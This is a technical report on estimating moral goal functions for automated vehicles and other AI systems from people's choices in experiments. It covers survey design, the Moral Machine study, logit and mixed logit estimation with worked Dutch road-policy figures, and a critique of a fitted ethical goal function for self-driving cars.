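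Flanigan and Si tested how forcing an answer affects the weights by simulating people who settled difficult choices by tossing a coin, by looking only at their most important attribute, or by favouring the patient most like themselves. The error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The decisions based on those weights were much less affected, losing on average at most 2.6% of what was at stake. In the worst single case, however, the loss ranged from 17% for people who looked at one attribute to 39% for those who favoured patients like themselves.

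### Checking the answers

Researchers often add a few tasks to check whether participants are paying attention. A dominance test includes one option that is better on every attribute, a repeated task presents the same choice twice, and an attention check asks for a specific response. Gros and colleagues used all three and removed two of their 89 participants after the dominance and attention checks.

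When a participant fails a dominance test by choosing the clearly worse option, the failure is hard to interpret. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* reviewed 112 experiments, 28 of which included such a test. Between 0% and 21% of participants failed, and 46% of the studies with a test excluded people for failing. Moral experiments have a further problem, because which option is "better" depends on the respondent's values. Someone who believes age should not count will see no dominant option if the only difference is that one victim is 80 and the other 20. A fair test has to use differences that everyone would rank the same way, such as a minor injury against a death with all else equal.

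Many careful people fail repeated tasks. Someone with a 70% chance of picking the first option has only a $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ chance of giving the same answer twice. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 91% of 161 respondents passed a test similar to a dominance test, but only 77% passed the repeated task. The researchers kept everyone because excluding those who failed hardly changed the relative weights. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* that no standard exists for how many failures make someone's data unacceptable. They recommend treating a failure as an unexpected answer to investigate. Removing people too readily is a particular concern for an ethical goal function, because those with unusual moral views may be the first to be excluded.

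Fatigue limits how many choice tasks each person can complete. Szinay and colleagues cite 18 as a feasible maximum, and most studies in a review they mention used 7 to 16. Gros and colleagues used 24, which gave them more data from each person but also gave participants more opportunity to start taking shortcuts.

### How many people?

A popular rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme, which *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* applies, puts the minimum number of respondents at

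$$N > \frac{500c}{t \times a}$$

where $c$ is the largest number of levels of any attribute, $t$ the number of tasks per person and $a$ the number of options per task. Orme advised at least doubling the result.

For the vehicle experiment, with four levels, 24 tasks and two described options, the rule gives a minimum of 42 people, and 87 remained after the checks. But Gros and colleagues estimated separate weights for severe and mild situations, and each person saw only about 9.6 severe tasks on average. For those tasks alone the minimum is about 104, so the weights for severe situations were estimated from fewer people than the rule recommends.

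The rule also ignores how strong the preferences are, and weak ones take more data to detect. *The value of social interactions and incentives*, a study of contact tracing in Singapore, instead used pilot estimates to calculate a required sample of 1,481 people. Even with a large sample, an experiment has to recruit the right people and offer them the right options.

### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course or swerve, either way killing one group of characters and sparing another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, with no option besides these two.

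The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 came from about 26 million possibilities. Two of these 12 focused on each of the first six factors, while the remaining three factors varied at random throughout. With so many participants, the researchers could cover far more combinations than an ordinary survey.

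The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old, meaning that respondents spared the young in roughly three choices in four. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Among the 492,921 people who also completed a demographic survey, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference.

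Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women.

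Participants chose to visit the site, so they do not represent their countries. They also knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car would have to work with probabilities. The figures are averages over the dilemmas the site generated, and a car would need further modelling to use them. Some of the same researchers helped to build a voting system that does such modelling with the site's data. Germany's ethics commission said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not think governments had to follow the results, but they warned that governments taking the commission's view should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

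### The option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubted that people wanted cars to discriminate at all. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. Roughly half had to choose which of two groups to save, and their answers closely matched those of the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among participants forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

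In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature in question. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), though 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. A third study asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other also considered age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

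In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the original question. Its first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when the second study used less flattering wording. They also argued that Moral Machine users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, age would have had no effect.

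Further evidence comes from 585,531 users who, after their 13 decisions, set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equality. Most preferences that were strong in the dilemmas were also strong on the sliders, including the preference for the young. Equality was the most common setting for gender and fitness. The sliders and dilemmas conflicted most clearly on social status, where users tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

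The wording clearly matters, but it cannot explain majorities of 85% to 93% for an option that mentioned killing. Some of the drop may also be due to the participants, who came from a different panel in the second study. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the earlier decisions, which may have influenced where people left it, although the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question. How strongly people favour the young therefore remains uncertain. On social status, both teams found that forced choices produced a preference that people rejected when they could state a policy directly.

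This does not necessarily mean that people are inconsistent, since someone might save the child in a particular accident and still not want cars to rank people by age. Flanigan and Si show that choices about single cases can completely fail to reveal such a view. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, and in each a rule must give a benefit to either Ann or Bob. A respondent gives equality a weight of 0.99 and helping family a weight of 0.01, and Ann is family. Equality favours giving Ann the benefit in one case if Bob gets it in the other, and giving it to Bob if Ann gets it in the other. Since the question does not mention the other case, these two considerations cancel out, and the tiny preference for family decides every answer. An ordinary model fits the answers perfectly but leads to a rule that gives Ann the benefit in both cases, which is almost the worst possible rule by the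 respondent's own standards.

More questions of the same kind would not help, because none of the answers can show a preference for equality. Researchers have to ask about whole rules, as Bigman and Gray did with their two cars. A choice experiment can reveal only the moral views that its options let people express. The vehicle experiment by Gros and colleagues has the same limitation, because they left out a lottery, which would decide at random who bears the harm, when they cut their ten candidate attributes to six. They asked participants afterwards which attributes a vehicle should never consider, but they estimated the weights only from the choices.

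### Letting each answer shape the next question

All the designs so far fix the questions in advance. Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. The earlier example of the two roads shows why this can reduce the number of questions needed. Two questions, with the back road's time score at 4 and then at 2, placed the weight of travel time between 0.27 and 0.33. A third question with the score at 3 would split that range at 0.30, so either answer would rule out about half of it. A score of 8 would waste the question, because the earlier answers already imply that the respondent would take the back road.

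With many attributes, the questions must narrow down a region of possible weights. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes four criteria for a good next question. Neither option should dominate the other, both should be feasible, the two answers should be about equally likely, and the remaining uncertainty should be similar in all directions.

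Keswani and colleagues compared two adaptive methods for learning moral preferences with questions chosen at random, using simulated people who answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The adaptive methods learned faster as long as a person's weights stayed the same. When the weights changed partway through, the methods kept choosing unsuitable questions because they still relied on the earlier answers. With five attributes, the better adaptive method soon recovered. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the survey.

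In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Keswani and colleagues had participants judge kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They report that many participants' weights varied considerably between sessions, and that for some repeated questions 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual one.

The type of inconsistency matters too. The better adaptive method kept its advantage when simulated people had fixed weights and made occasional mistakes between close options, but lost almost all of it when their weights fluctuated from one question to the next. The advantage also shrank when the simulated people based their choices on attributes the survey did not include, because the method was choosing its questions using a wrong model.

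Some newer methods need fewer questions because they try to learn less about people's preferences. Comparing 15 alternatives in every possible pair takes 105 questions, and *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) reduces the number by looking only for the best alternative. This suits a committee choosing between 15 proposals, but it is less suitable for a self-driving car, which needs weights that also work in situations nobody has listed.

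Flanigan and Si learn more from each question by letting people say they are undecided. An undecided answer shows that the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, or that little is at stake. In simulations with moderate indecision, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when the simulated people had to choose and 0.34 when the researchers discarded undecided answers. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from random noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might also say they are undecided to avoid the effort of thinking.

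## Estimating weights from choices

Researchers estimate weights from respondents' choices. For example, in a small Dutch experiment reported in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people who regularly drive to work about proposed national road investments. In each choice task, respondents supported or opposed one scheme, and opposing it meant keeping the current situation. Every scheme raised or lowered each of four things by a fixed amount.

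| Attribute | Change, up or down | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Car tax, per owner per year | €300 | −0.98 |
| Travel time, per working day | 20 minutes | −0.52 |
| Serious traffic injuries per year | 100 | −1.11 |
| Traffic deaths per year | 5 | −0.79 |

Every respondent judged all 16 possible schemes, which produced 1,584 answers. Chorus and colleagues also fitted a model with a penalty for trading lives against money or time, but their model without the penalty is enough to show how estimation works.

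### From a score to a probability

A random utility model gives each option a score with two parts:

$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

The systematic part, $V$, depends on the attributes. The error term, $\varepsilon$, covers everything else that influences an answer. In the simplest version, $V$ is a weighted sum, like the scores of the two roads:

$$V = \beta_{tax}x_{tax} + \beta_{time}x_{time} + \beta_{injuries}x_{injuries} + \beta_{deaths}x_{deaths}$$

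Each $x$ is +1 if the scheme increases the attribute and −1 if it decreases it, and each $\beta$ is a weight. All four weights are negative because people dislike higher taxes, longer journeys, injuries and deaths.

One scheme lowers tax and travel time but leads to more injuries and deaths. Its systematic score $V$ is 0.98 + 0.52 − 1.11 − 0.79 = −0.40. The current situation has a score of 0.93. The researchers estimate this constant along with the weights, and it reflects a general reluctance to accept any scheme. If $V$ were the whole score, nobody would support this scheme, but 29% of respondents did.

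The error term makes room for them. A respondent supports the scheme if its full score is higher than that of the status quo:

$$V_{scheme} + \varepsilon_{scheme} > V_{quo} + \varepsilon_{quo}$$

Moving the errors to one side gives

$$\varepsilon_{quo} - \varepsilon_{scheme} < V_{scheme} - V_{quo}$$

The right-hand side is −0.40 − 0.93 = −1.33. The probability of support is therefore the probability that the difference between the two errors is below −1.33. To calculate it, researchers have to assume something about how the errors vary. The logit model assumes that each option's error is independent of the others and follows a particular lopsided bell curve, the type I extreme value distribution. The probability then has a simple form:

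$$P(scheme) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_{scheme} - V_{quo})}} = \frac{e^{V_{scheme}}}{e^{V_{scheme}} + e^{V_{quo}}}$$

With more than two options, the denominator has a term for each of them:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

For the scheme above, $e^{-0.40}$ is 0.67 and $e^{0.93}$ is 2.53, so the predicted support is 0.67 / (0.67 + 2.53), or about 21%, which is 8 percentage points too low. Over all 16 schemes, the predictions are off by 3.3 points on average.

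### Finding the weights

A computer estimates the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Suppose a respondent supports the scheme that improves all four things and opposes the one that gives up safety for tax and time. Under the weights in the table, these answers have probabilities of 0.92 and 0.79, so the probability of both is 0.73. If the weights and the constant were all zero, each answer would have a probability of 0.5 and the probability of both would be 0.25. These answers are therefore evidence for the weights in the table. Support for both schemes would be evidence against them, because its probability under those weights is only 0.92 × 0.21 = 0.19, which is less than 0.25.

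The likelihood of a set of weights is the product of these probabilities over all 1,584 answers. The computer adjusts the weights until it cannot raise the likelihood any further, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. Even for the best weights, the product is only about $10^{-313}$, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This sum, the log-likelihood, is −721.2 for the best weights and −1,097.9 if every answer is a coin toss.

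With the best weights, the model's average predictions match the average support at each level of all four attributes. For example, the eight schemes with lower taxes had 51% support on average and the eight with higher taxes had 20%, and the model's predictions average 51% and 20% too. The model can still be wrong about how people react to particular combinations of attributes.

### What the weights mean

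Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at −1.33 and the predicted support at 21%. For the same reason, the constant can be +0.93 for the status quo or −0.93 for every scheme.

This makes published scores easy to misread. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) uses the same data to simulate an AI system that chooses policies for a society. Its scores for the schemes include the constant as a bonus, so the scheme above scores 0.52 instead of −0.40. The schemes stay in the same order, but a positive score there does not mean that a scheme beats the current situation.

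The choices also show only the differences between an attribute's levels, so car tax has two levels but one weight, 1.96. Researchers could instead make "lower tax" the reference level with a value of 0 and give "higher tax" −1.96. If they did this for all four attributes, the weights would change and every scheme would start with 3.40 points, but the predictions would stay the same. An attribute with four levels has three weights, each relative to a reference. A weight of zero may therefore mean only that researchers chose that level as the reference, not that people are indifferent to it.

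The size of a weight also depends on the amounts in the survey. The weight on serious injuries is larger than the weight on deaths, but it is for 100 injuries, while the weight on deaths is for 5 deaths. Chorus and colleagues had used a pilot with 30 people to find amounts that would matter about equally, which is partly why the weights are similar. Dividing each weight by its amount gives 0.0111 per injury and 0.158 per death, so one death counts as much as about 14 serious injuries.

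Ratios like this are exchange rates. The tax weight is about 0.0033 per euro, so preventing one death a year is worth about €48 in annual tax for each car owner. Given the margins of error in the two weights, the plausible range is about €38 to €59. In a country with eight million car owners, €48 each would total almost €400 million a year per death prevented. Respondents probably did not have such a sum in mind, since the choice tasks stated the tax per owner. The exchange rates also assume that effects are proportional to the size of the change, which an experiment with two levels per attribute cannot test.

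### Why two sets of weights cannot be compared directly

A second group of commuters could have exactly the same priorities but answer less carefully, with errors twice as large. Their scores would be $V + 2\varepsilon$. Halving all the scores does not change which option is higher, so these people would choose exactly as if their scores were $V/2 + \varepsilon$. The logit model fixes the size of the errors, so its estimated weights would be half as large, at −0.49 for tax, −0.40 for deaths, and so on. Predicted support for the best scheme would fall from 92% to 77%, and support for the scheme that gives up safety would rise from 21% to 34%.

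The second group's exchange rate is also €48, so it would be a mistake to conclude from its weights that it cares half as much about deaths. Groups with the same weight on deaths can also have different exchange rates. If a third group had the first group's weight of −0.79 on deaths but a weight of −1.96 on tax, its members would pay only €24 to prevent a death.

The scale of the weights is their overall size. A single data set is not enough to separate the scale from the weights, and *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* notes that researchers usually set the scale to 1.

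Chorus and colleagues also fitted a mixed logit model to the Dutch data. A mixed logit lets weights vary from person to person and estimates their average and spread. In the simplest version, only the constant for the status quo varied. It had an average of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so about one person in ten leaned towards change.

| | Logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo constant | 0.93 | 1.02 (average) |
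| Tax | −0.98 | −1.08 |
| Travel time | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| Injuries | −1.11 | −1.23 |
| Deaths | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Tax per death prevented | €48 | €49 |

All five numbers are 10% to 12% larger in the mixed logit, even though both models use the same answers. The mixed logit accounts for some of the variation that the ordinary logit treats as error. With less error left over, the weights are larger relative to it, but the exchange rate hardly changes.

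Even the presentation of a survey can affect the scale. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* compared four versions of an experiment on how people travel that differed in whether the options had names. The scales differed significantly, but the weights did not once the researchers allowed for scale. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of choice experiments, suggests comparing ratios of weights, along with their margins of error, rather than the weights themselves.

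Scale doesn't affect which option a machine with a single goal function chooses, since doubling every score doesn't change which option scores highest. It matters when a designer combines functions from different experiments. If the designer adds a function fitted to soldiers' answers to one fitted to civilians' answers, the group that answered more consistently will have more influence. Converting both to euros of tax would remove the difference in scale, but it would give more influence to people who care little about tax.

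### How well the model fits

The most common measure of fit, rho-squared, compares the model's log-likelihood with that of a simpler model:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{-721.2}{-1097.9} = 0.34$$

It is 0 if the model does no better than tossing a coin and 1 if it predicts every answer with certainty. The score depends on which simpler model is used for comparison. The software company SAS uses one that keeps its constant, so it already accounts for people opposing most schemes. By that definition, the Dutch model scores only about 0.30.

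A rho-squared of 0.34 is close to the maximum for a model that treats all respondents alike. Such a model would fit best if it predicted the exact share of support for each scheme, which would give a log-likelihood of about −707 and a rho-squared of 0.36. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from people answering the same question differently, so a better formula for $V$ would not remove it.

The hit rate, the share of answers that match the option with the higher predicted probability, is easier to understand. The published percentages imply a hit rate of about 78% for the linear model. Always predicting "oppose" would be right about 65% of the time, and predicting the actual majority answer for each scheme would add only half a point to the 78%. The hit rate also ignores the size of the predicted probability, so a correct prediction made at 51% counts the same as one made at 99%.

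Adding weights to a model never lowers its best likelihood, even if the new weights only fit accidents in the data. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, therefore charges for each of them:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, $N$ the number of answers and $\ln L$ the log-likelihood. A lower value is better. Martinho and colleagues report 1,479.3 for the linear model. With 1,584 answers, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.7 to be worth including.

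Allowing people to differ easily passes this test. When Chorus and colleagues let the constant and all four weights vary between people in a mixed logit, the log-likelihood rose to −585.6, well above the limit of −707. This implies a BIC of about 1,245, even with five more parameters. The improvement is this large because the model can account for the same person having given 16 answers. People differed much more about travel time than about deaths. Someone at the 84th percentile weighted time about 13 times as heavily as someone at the 16th, compared with about three times for deaths. Martinho and colleagues instead sorted the respondents into a few groups with different weights.

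### When two options are nearly the same

In a logit model, the odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are $e^{V_i - V_j}$, regardless of which other options are available. Anyone who uses the model therefore assumes this property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives the logit formula from this property and a few conditions requiring that choices stay the same when options are relabelled or their scores are shifted.

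The logit model can give absurd results. Suppose the survey offered the scheme with 21% predicted support twice, under two names. Sensible respondents would split their support between the two copies, and 79% would still prefer the status quo. The model instead gives each copy 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.67 + 2.53), or 17%, so total predicted support rises to 35% even though the survey offers nothing new.

The Dutch experiment had only two options per task, so this problem could not arise and the experiment could not test for it. A self-driving car may have dozens of almost identical paths to choose from. These near-duplicates do no harm if the car takes the path with the highest score, but weights estimated from tasks with several similar options may already be wrong.

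A mixed logit can handle similar options better, because someone who likes one of them more than average will also like the other. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) point out in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that a suitable mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. But some behaviour does not fit any random utility model. In experiments on decoys, people became more likely to choose an option when researchers added another that was clearly worse than it. That cannot happen if each option has its own score and people choose the one with the highest score.

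### From predicting choices to setting a goal

So far the weights only describe how people choose. Bierlaire's *Introduction to choice models* presents the theory as an account of how people behave, not how they should, and Chorus and colleagues present their own models similarly. But Martinho and colleagues treat a set of weights as a moral theory on which an AI system could act, a step that a good fit cannot justify by itself.

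The best argument for having a machine maximise $V$ is that people make mistakes. Respondents misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button. If the error term contained only such mistakes, $V$ would show what people would choose without them, and a machine that maximised $V$ would follow their values more reliably than they do. Elands and colleagues want a similar machine, one that decides as qualified people would given enough time and information.

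But the error term also contains other things. EPFL's lecture slides *Choice theory* list the sources of uncertainty that the economist Charles Manski identified in 1973, including attributes and differences in taste that the analyst did not observe. For example, a commuter might accept more injuries in return for lower taxes because poorer drivers are struggling to keep their cars. The survey has no attribute for this, so the reason ends up in $\varepsilon$. A forecaster can accept this as long as such reasons are equally common in the population being forecast, but an ethical goal function may leave out something it ought to contain.

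The prediction of 21% support could also mean two different things. Either about a fifth of people firmly support the scheme and the rest firmly oppose it, or everyone is torn and would support it about one time in five. Hess and colleagues recount that the economists Block and Marschak developed random utility models with a wavering individual in mind, while McFadden applied them to a population of people with different tastes. McFadden argued that the two readings are formally equivalent, so a forecaster does not have to choose between them. For a government, though, settled disagreement is a different problem from widespread doubt. Asking the same people again would help to show which of the two it faces.

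Doubt about a choice can have different causes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which a person has several consistent rankings and uses a different one each time, so the changing answers are not errors. Flanigan and Si contrast two cases in which someone may be unable to choose. In the first, a trolley will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. In the second, it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the answers split evenly in both cases, a logit model gives each a score difference of zero. A machine could decide the second case by tossing a coin, but many people would want it to treat the first differently.

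A machine that maximises $V$ also always chooses the option with the higher score, however small the difference. One Dutch scheme lowered tax, travel time and deaths but led to 100 more serious injuries. It scores 1.18, compared with 0.93 for the status quo, so the machine would adopt it. The model predicted 56% support, but only 46% of respondents were in favour. This 10-point forecasting error would lead the machine to impose a scheme that most of the people whose choices produced the weights had rejected.

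Another danger is that a machine looking for the highest score may find options unlike any in the survey. One such scheme could give every car owner €3,000 a year and cause 50 more deaths, with no change in injuries or travel time. Both changes are ten times as large as those the commuters were asked about, so the score is 9.8 − 7.9 = 1.9, and the model predicts 73% support. Hess and colleagues consider it reasonable to use some models only within a limited range. A forecaster can avoid asking questions outside that range, but a machine's actions must be explicitly restricted to it.

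Accurate predictions do not show that the model represents people's reasoning. McFadden (1976) noted in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit model without any theory of choice. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) distinguishes a machine that reaches the same moral judgements as people from one that reaches them in a similar way. The difference matters most in new situations, where a model that matched people's judgements on earlier cases may not match them.

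Even if the model were perfect, someone would have to decide which parts of it belong in the goal. The commuters knew they would pay the tax themselves, so the weight on the tax may reflect their own finances as well as their views on good policy. The constant of 0.93 is even harder to interpret, because it may reflect sensible caution about large projects, inertia, or worries about things the survey left out, such as the environment. The machine adopts five of the 16 schemes if it keeps the constant, and eight if it drops the constant and adopts every scheme with a score above zero. The three additional schemes had the support of 42%, 44% and 30% of respondents.

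## A fitted ethical goal function for automated vehicles

In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published an ethical goal function for automated vehicles, whose weights they estimated from people's choices. TNO, the institute that proposed such experiments in 2019, funded the work. The function is simple enough to calculate by hand, so outsiders can check which parts come from the participants' answers and which come from the researchers' decisions.

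### Where the attributes came from

Participants in an earlier study had rated most of the attributes. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, presented 100 people on a university campus with a series of traffic situations. Each had a critical version, in which lives were at stake, and a non-critical version closer to ordinary driving. In one critical version, a car with a defective brake wire approaches a crossing where a lawyer and a cashier are walking. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten attributes was to the car's decision.

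Participants rated four attributes clearly differently in the critical and non-critical versions. Physical harm (4.6 against 3.9) and psychological harm (3.7 against 2.8) seemed more relevant in critical situations, while legality (2.4 against 3.1) and avoiding damage to the car (2.0 against 3.8) seemed more relevant in non-critical ones. The later choice experiment therefore has separate weights for each kind of situation. The environmental harm attribute came from participants who wanted the car to consider the surroundings of a crash, and it includes damage to property and animals.

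The choice experiment left out perceived vulnerability, such as a disability that makes it harder to get out of the way, although it had the third-highest average rating in both kinds of situation. The experiment did include moral responsibility, legality and age, which were rated lower. Other elicitation studies in Gros's thesis may have ranked vulnerability lower. Without it, the function gives the same score to hitting a wheelchair user as to hitting someone who could have jumped aside, all else being equal.

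### The weights

For the choice experiment, Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch campus and analysed the answers of 87. About 80% were between 18 and 24, nobody was over 54, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. Each person answered 24 tasks from a set of 30. In the 12 critical tasks, both actions led to a severe injury or a death, while in the other 18, both led to a minor injury or none. Participants chose the third option, no action by the vehicle, only 3.4% of the time.

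The researchers fitted one logit model to the critical tasks and another to the non-critical ones. The table shows how much an action's score changes when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. (The figures are differences between the published weights, since only differences affect a choice.)

| Change | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury instead of none | – | −1.12 |
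| Death instead of severe injury | −1.15 | – |
| Severe trauma instead of moderate distress | −0.55 | −1.46 |
| Victim partly responsible instead of fully | −1.40 | −0.11 |
| Victim not responsible instead of fully | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Victim of outside factors instead of fully responsible | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| Victim aged 50–70 instead of over 80 | −0.33 | +0.19 |
| Victim aged 20–49 instead of over 80 | −1.77 | −0.15 |
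| Child instead of person over 80 | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Minor infraction instead of none | −1.71 | −0.60 |
| Moderate infraction instead of none | −1.24 | −0.67 |
| Severe violation instead of none | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Low environmental damage instead of minimal | +0.49 | +0.02 |
| Moderate environmental damage instead of minimal | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| High environmental damage instead of minimal | −0.60 | −0.66 |

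Most of the signs are as expected. People dislike death, trauma and lawbreaking, and they would rather the harm fell on someone who caused the danger. The order of the levels is less convincing. In critical tasks, the function penalizes briefly crossing into a bus lane more than speeding through a residential area, penalizes harming an adult under 50 more than harming a child, and gives a better score to a little environmental damage than to hardly any. Some participants may hold such views, but errors in the estimates are a more likely explanation.

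### One decision, worked through

The function has two stages. The car first compares the harm groups of the two actions. If one action leads to a minor injury or none and the other to a severe injury or death, the car takes the less harmful action, whatever the other attributes are. If both actions are in the same harm group, the car scores each action by adding up its weights for that group and takes the one with the higher score.

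The vehicle question near the start of this report, in which both actions cause a minor injury and a little distress, goes straight to the second stage.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| Low distress | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Responsibility | −0.68 (outside factors) | −0.49 (not responsible) |
| Age | 0 (over 80) | −0.15 (20–49) |
| Legality | −0.60 (minor infraction) | −1.01 (severe violation) |
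| Environment | −0.66 (high damage) | 0 (minimal damage) |
| Total | −3.27 | −2.98 |

The car takes the second action. It runs a red light, or does something equally illegal, and injures the younger person to avoid major damage to its surroundings. Without the environmental attribute, the totals would be −2.61 and −2.98, and the car would take the first action. Yet 23% of participants said a vehicle should never consider environmental harm, a higher share than for any other attribute, and only 9% said a vehicle should always consider it.

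The margin is also small. The weights imply that about 57% of people deciding between these two actions would choose the second. If the errors in the weights were independent, the standard error of the 0.29 gap would be about 0.48, so another sample from the same campus could easily have reversed the decision.

### A rule the answers could not test

No task mixed the two harm groups, so Gros and colleagues could not estimate the first-stage rule from the answers. They imposed it because physical harm had dominated people's decisions in their pilot study. All participants in the main experiment also said that a vehicle should always consider physical harm, but this is a weaker requirement than always putting it first.

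The rule is plausible when the outcomes are certain, since few people would accept a stranger's death to spare someone a small fracture. But a real car has to work with probabilities. Suppose its engineers class an action as critical once the chance of a severe injury reaches 5%. An action with a 5.1% chance would then lose to one with a 4.9% chance, even if the second also involved a severe traffic violation and a certain minor injury to a child. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold creates grey zones, and they question whether ethical priorities should change with the severity of the situation. They also point out that braking may turn a critical situation into a non-critical one, so the car would switch to different weights partway through a manoeuvre.

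Including a few mixed tasks would have tested the rule by showing whether nearly everyone avoids severe harm regardless of the other attributes. The function also cannot distinguish between killing one person and killing five, because none of the levels specifies how many people are hurt.

### What the data cannot pin down

Each model has three constants, one for each action and one for doing nothing. They are 2.44, 2.15 and −4.60 in the critical model, and 1.68, 1.80 and −3.48 in the non-critical model. Each set adds up to about zero, which suggests that the data determine only the differences between the constants and that the software centred them on zero. Gros and colleagues interpret the lower constant for doing nothing in critical tasks as a greater sense of obligation to make a choice, but the size of that constant depends partly on this arbitrary centring.

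The levels have the same problem. According to Gros and colleagues, the first level of each attribute is a baseline with a weight of zero. However, the models have 23 and 25 parameters, which matches the three constants plus every level in the tasks, including the baselines. Some of the baseline zeros also have standard errors, which a number fixed in advance would not have. In the non-critical model, the published weights add up to −2.20 for each of four attributes. This coincidence is hard to explain by people's moral views, but it makes sense if the totals are arbitrary.

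Comparisons between two actions are still valid because each action has one level of every attribute, so the arbitrary part cancels out. The published significance tests are less useful because they compare single levels with a zero that may be arbitrary. For example, the published weight for a minor injury in non-critical tasks is −0.03 and not significant, although participants clearly preferred no injury.

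A more serious limitation is the small number of critical tasks. Twelve tasks produce 12 splits between the first and second action, but the model has to estimate 14 differences between levels: one each for physical and psychological harm, and three for each of the other four attributes. Twelve equations cannot determine 14 unknowns, so the rest of the information has to come from the opt-outs. If participants opted out equally often in both kinds of task, there were only about 29 opt-outs in the critical ones. This lack of information may explain the strange order of some levels. More participants would only measure the same 12 splits more precisely. More tasks would help, and different people could see different tasks, so nobody would have to answer more questions.

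### Correlated estimates

Gros and colleagues also found strong correlations between the estimated weights. In the critical model, 13 pairs of weights had correlations above 0.8 in absolute value, as did 30 pairs in the non-critical model. They interpret some of these as links in people's moral thinking. For instance, they take a correlation of 0.93 between the weights for moderate and severe traffic violations as evidence that people mentally group legal breaches together.

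But these are correlations between errors in the estimates, and the design of the experiment alone can produce them. Suppose that in every task, the action with a severe violation was also the one that harmed a child. The answers would determine only the sum of the two weights, say −3, so weights of −1 and −2 would fit as well as −2 and −1. If one estimate is too high, the other must be too low, so their errors have a correlation of −1. This would happen even if participants saw no connection between children and traffic law. Positive correlations can also arise when no level of an attribute is fixed, because the estimates for all its levels can then rise or fall together.

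Gros and colleagues consider this kind of explanation for one puzzling pair, victims of outside factors and moderate environmental damage. They also treat the correlations as a statistical problem when they prepare to test the models, dropping or merging weights until about 14 remain in each model. To find links in moral thinking, they would need to estimate interactions between attributes, which they leave to future work. This seems worthwhile, because some participants said responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child.

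### How well the function predicts

The critical model has a rho-squared of 0.43, which Gros and colleagues describe as a strong fit. They measure it against a model in which all three options are equally likely. For 837 answers, the log-likelihood of that model is −837 × ln 3 = −919.5, so

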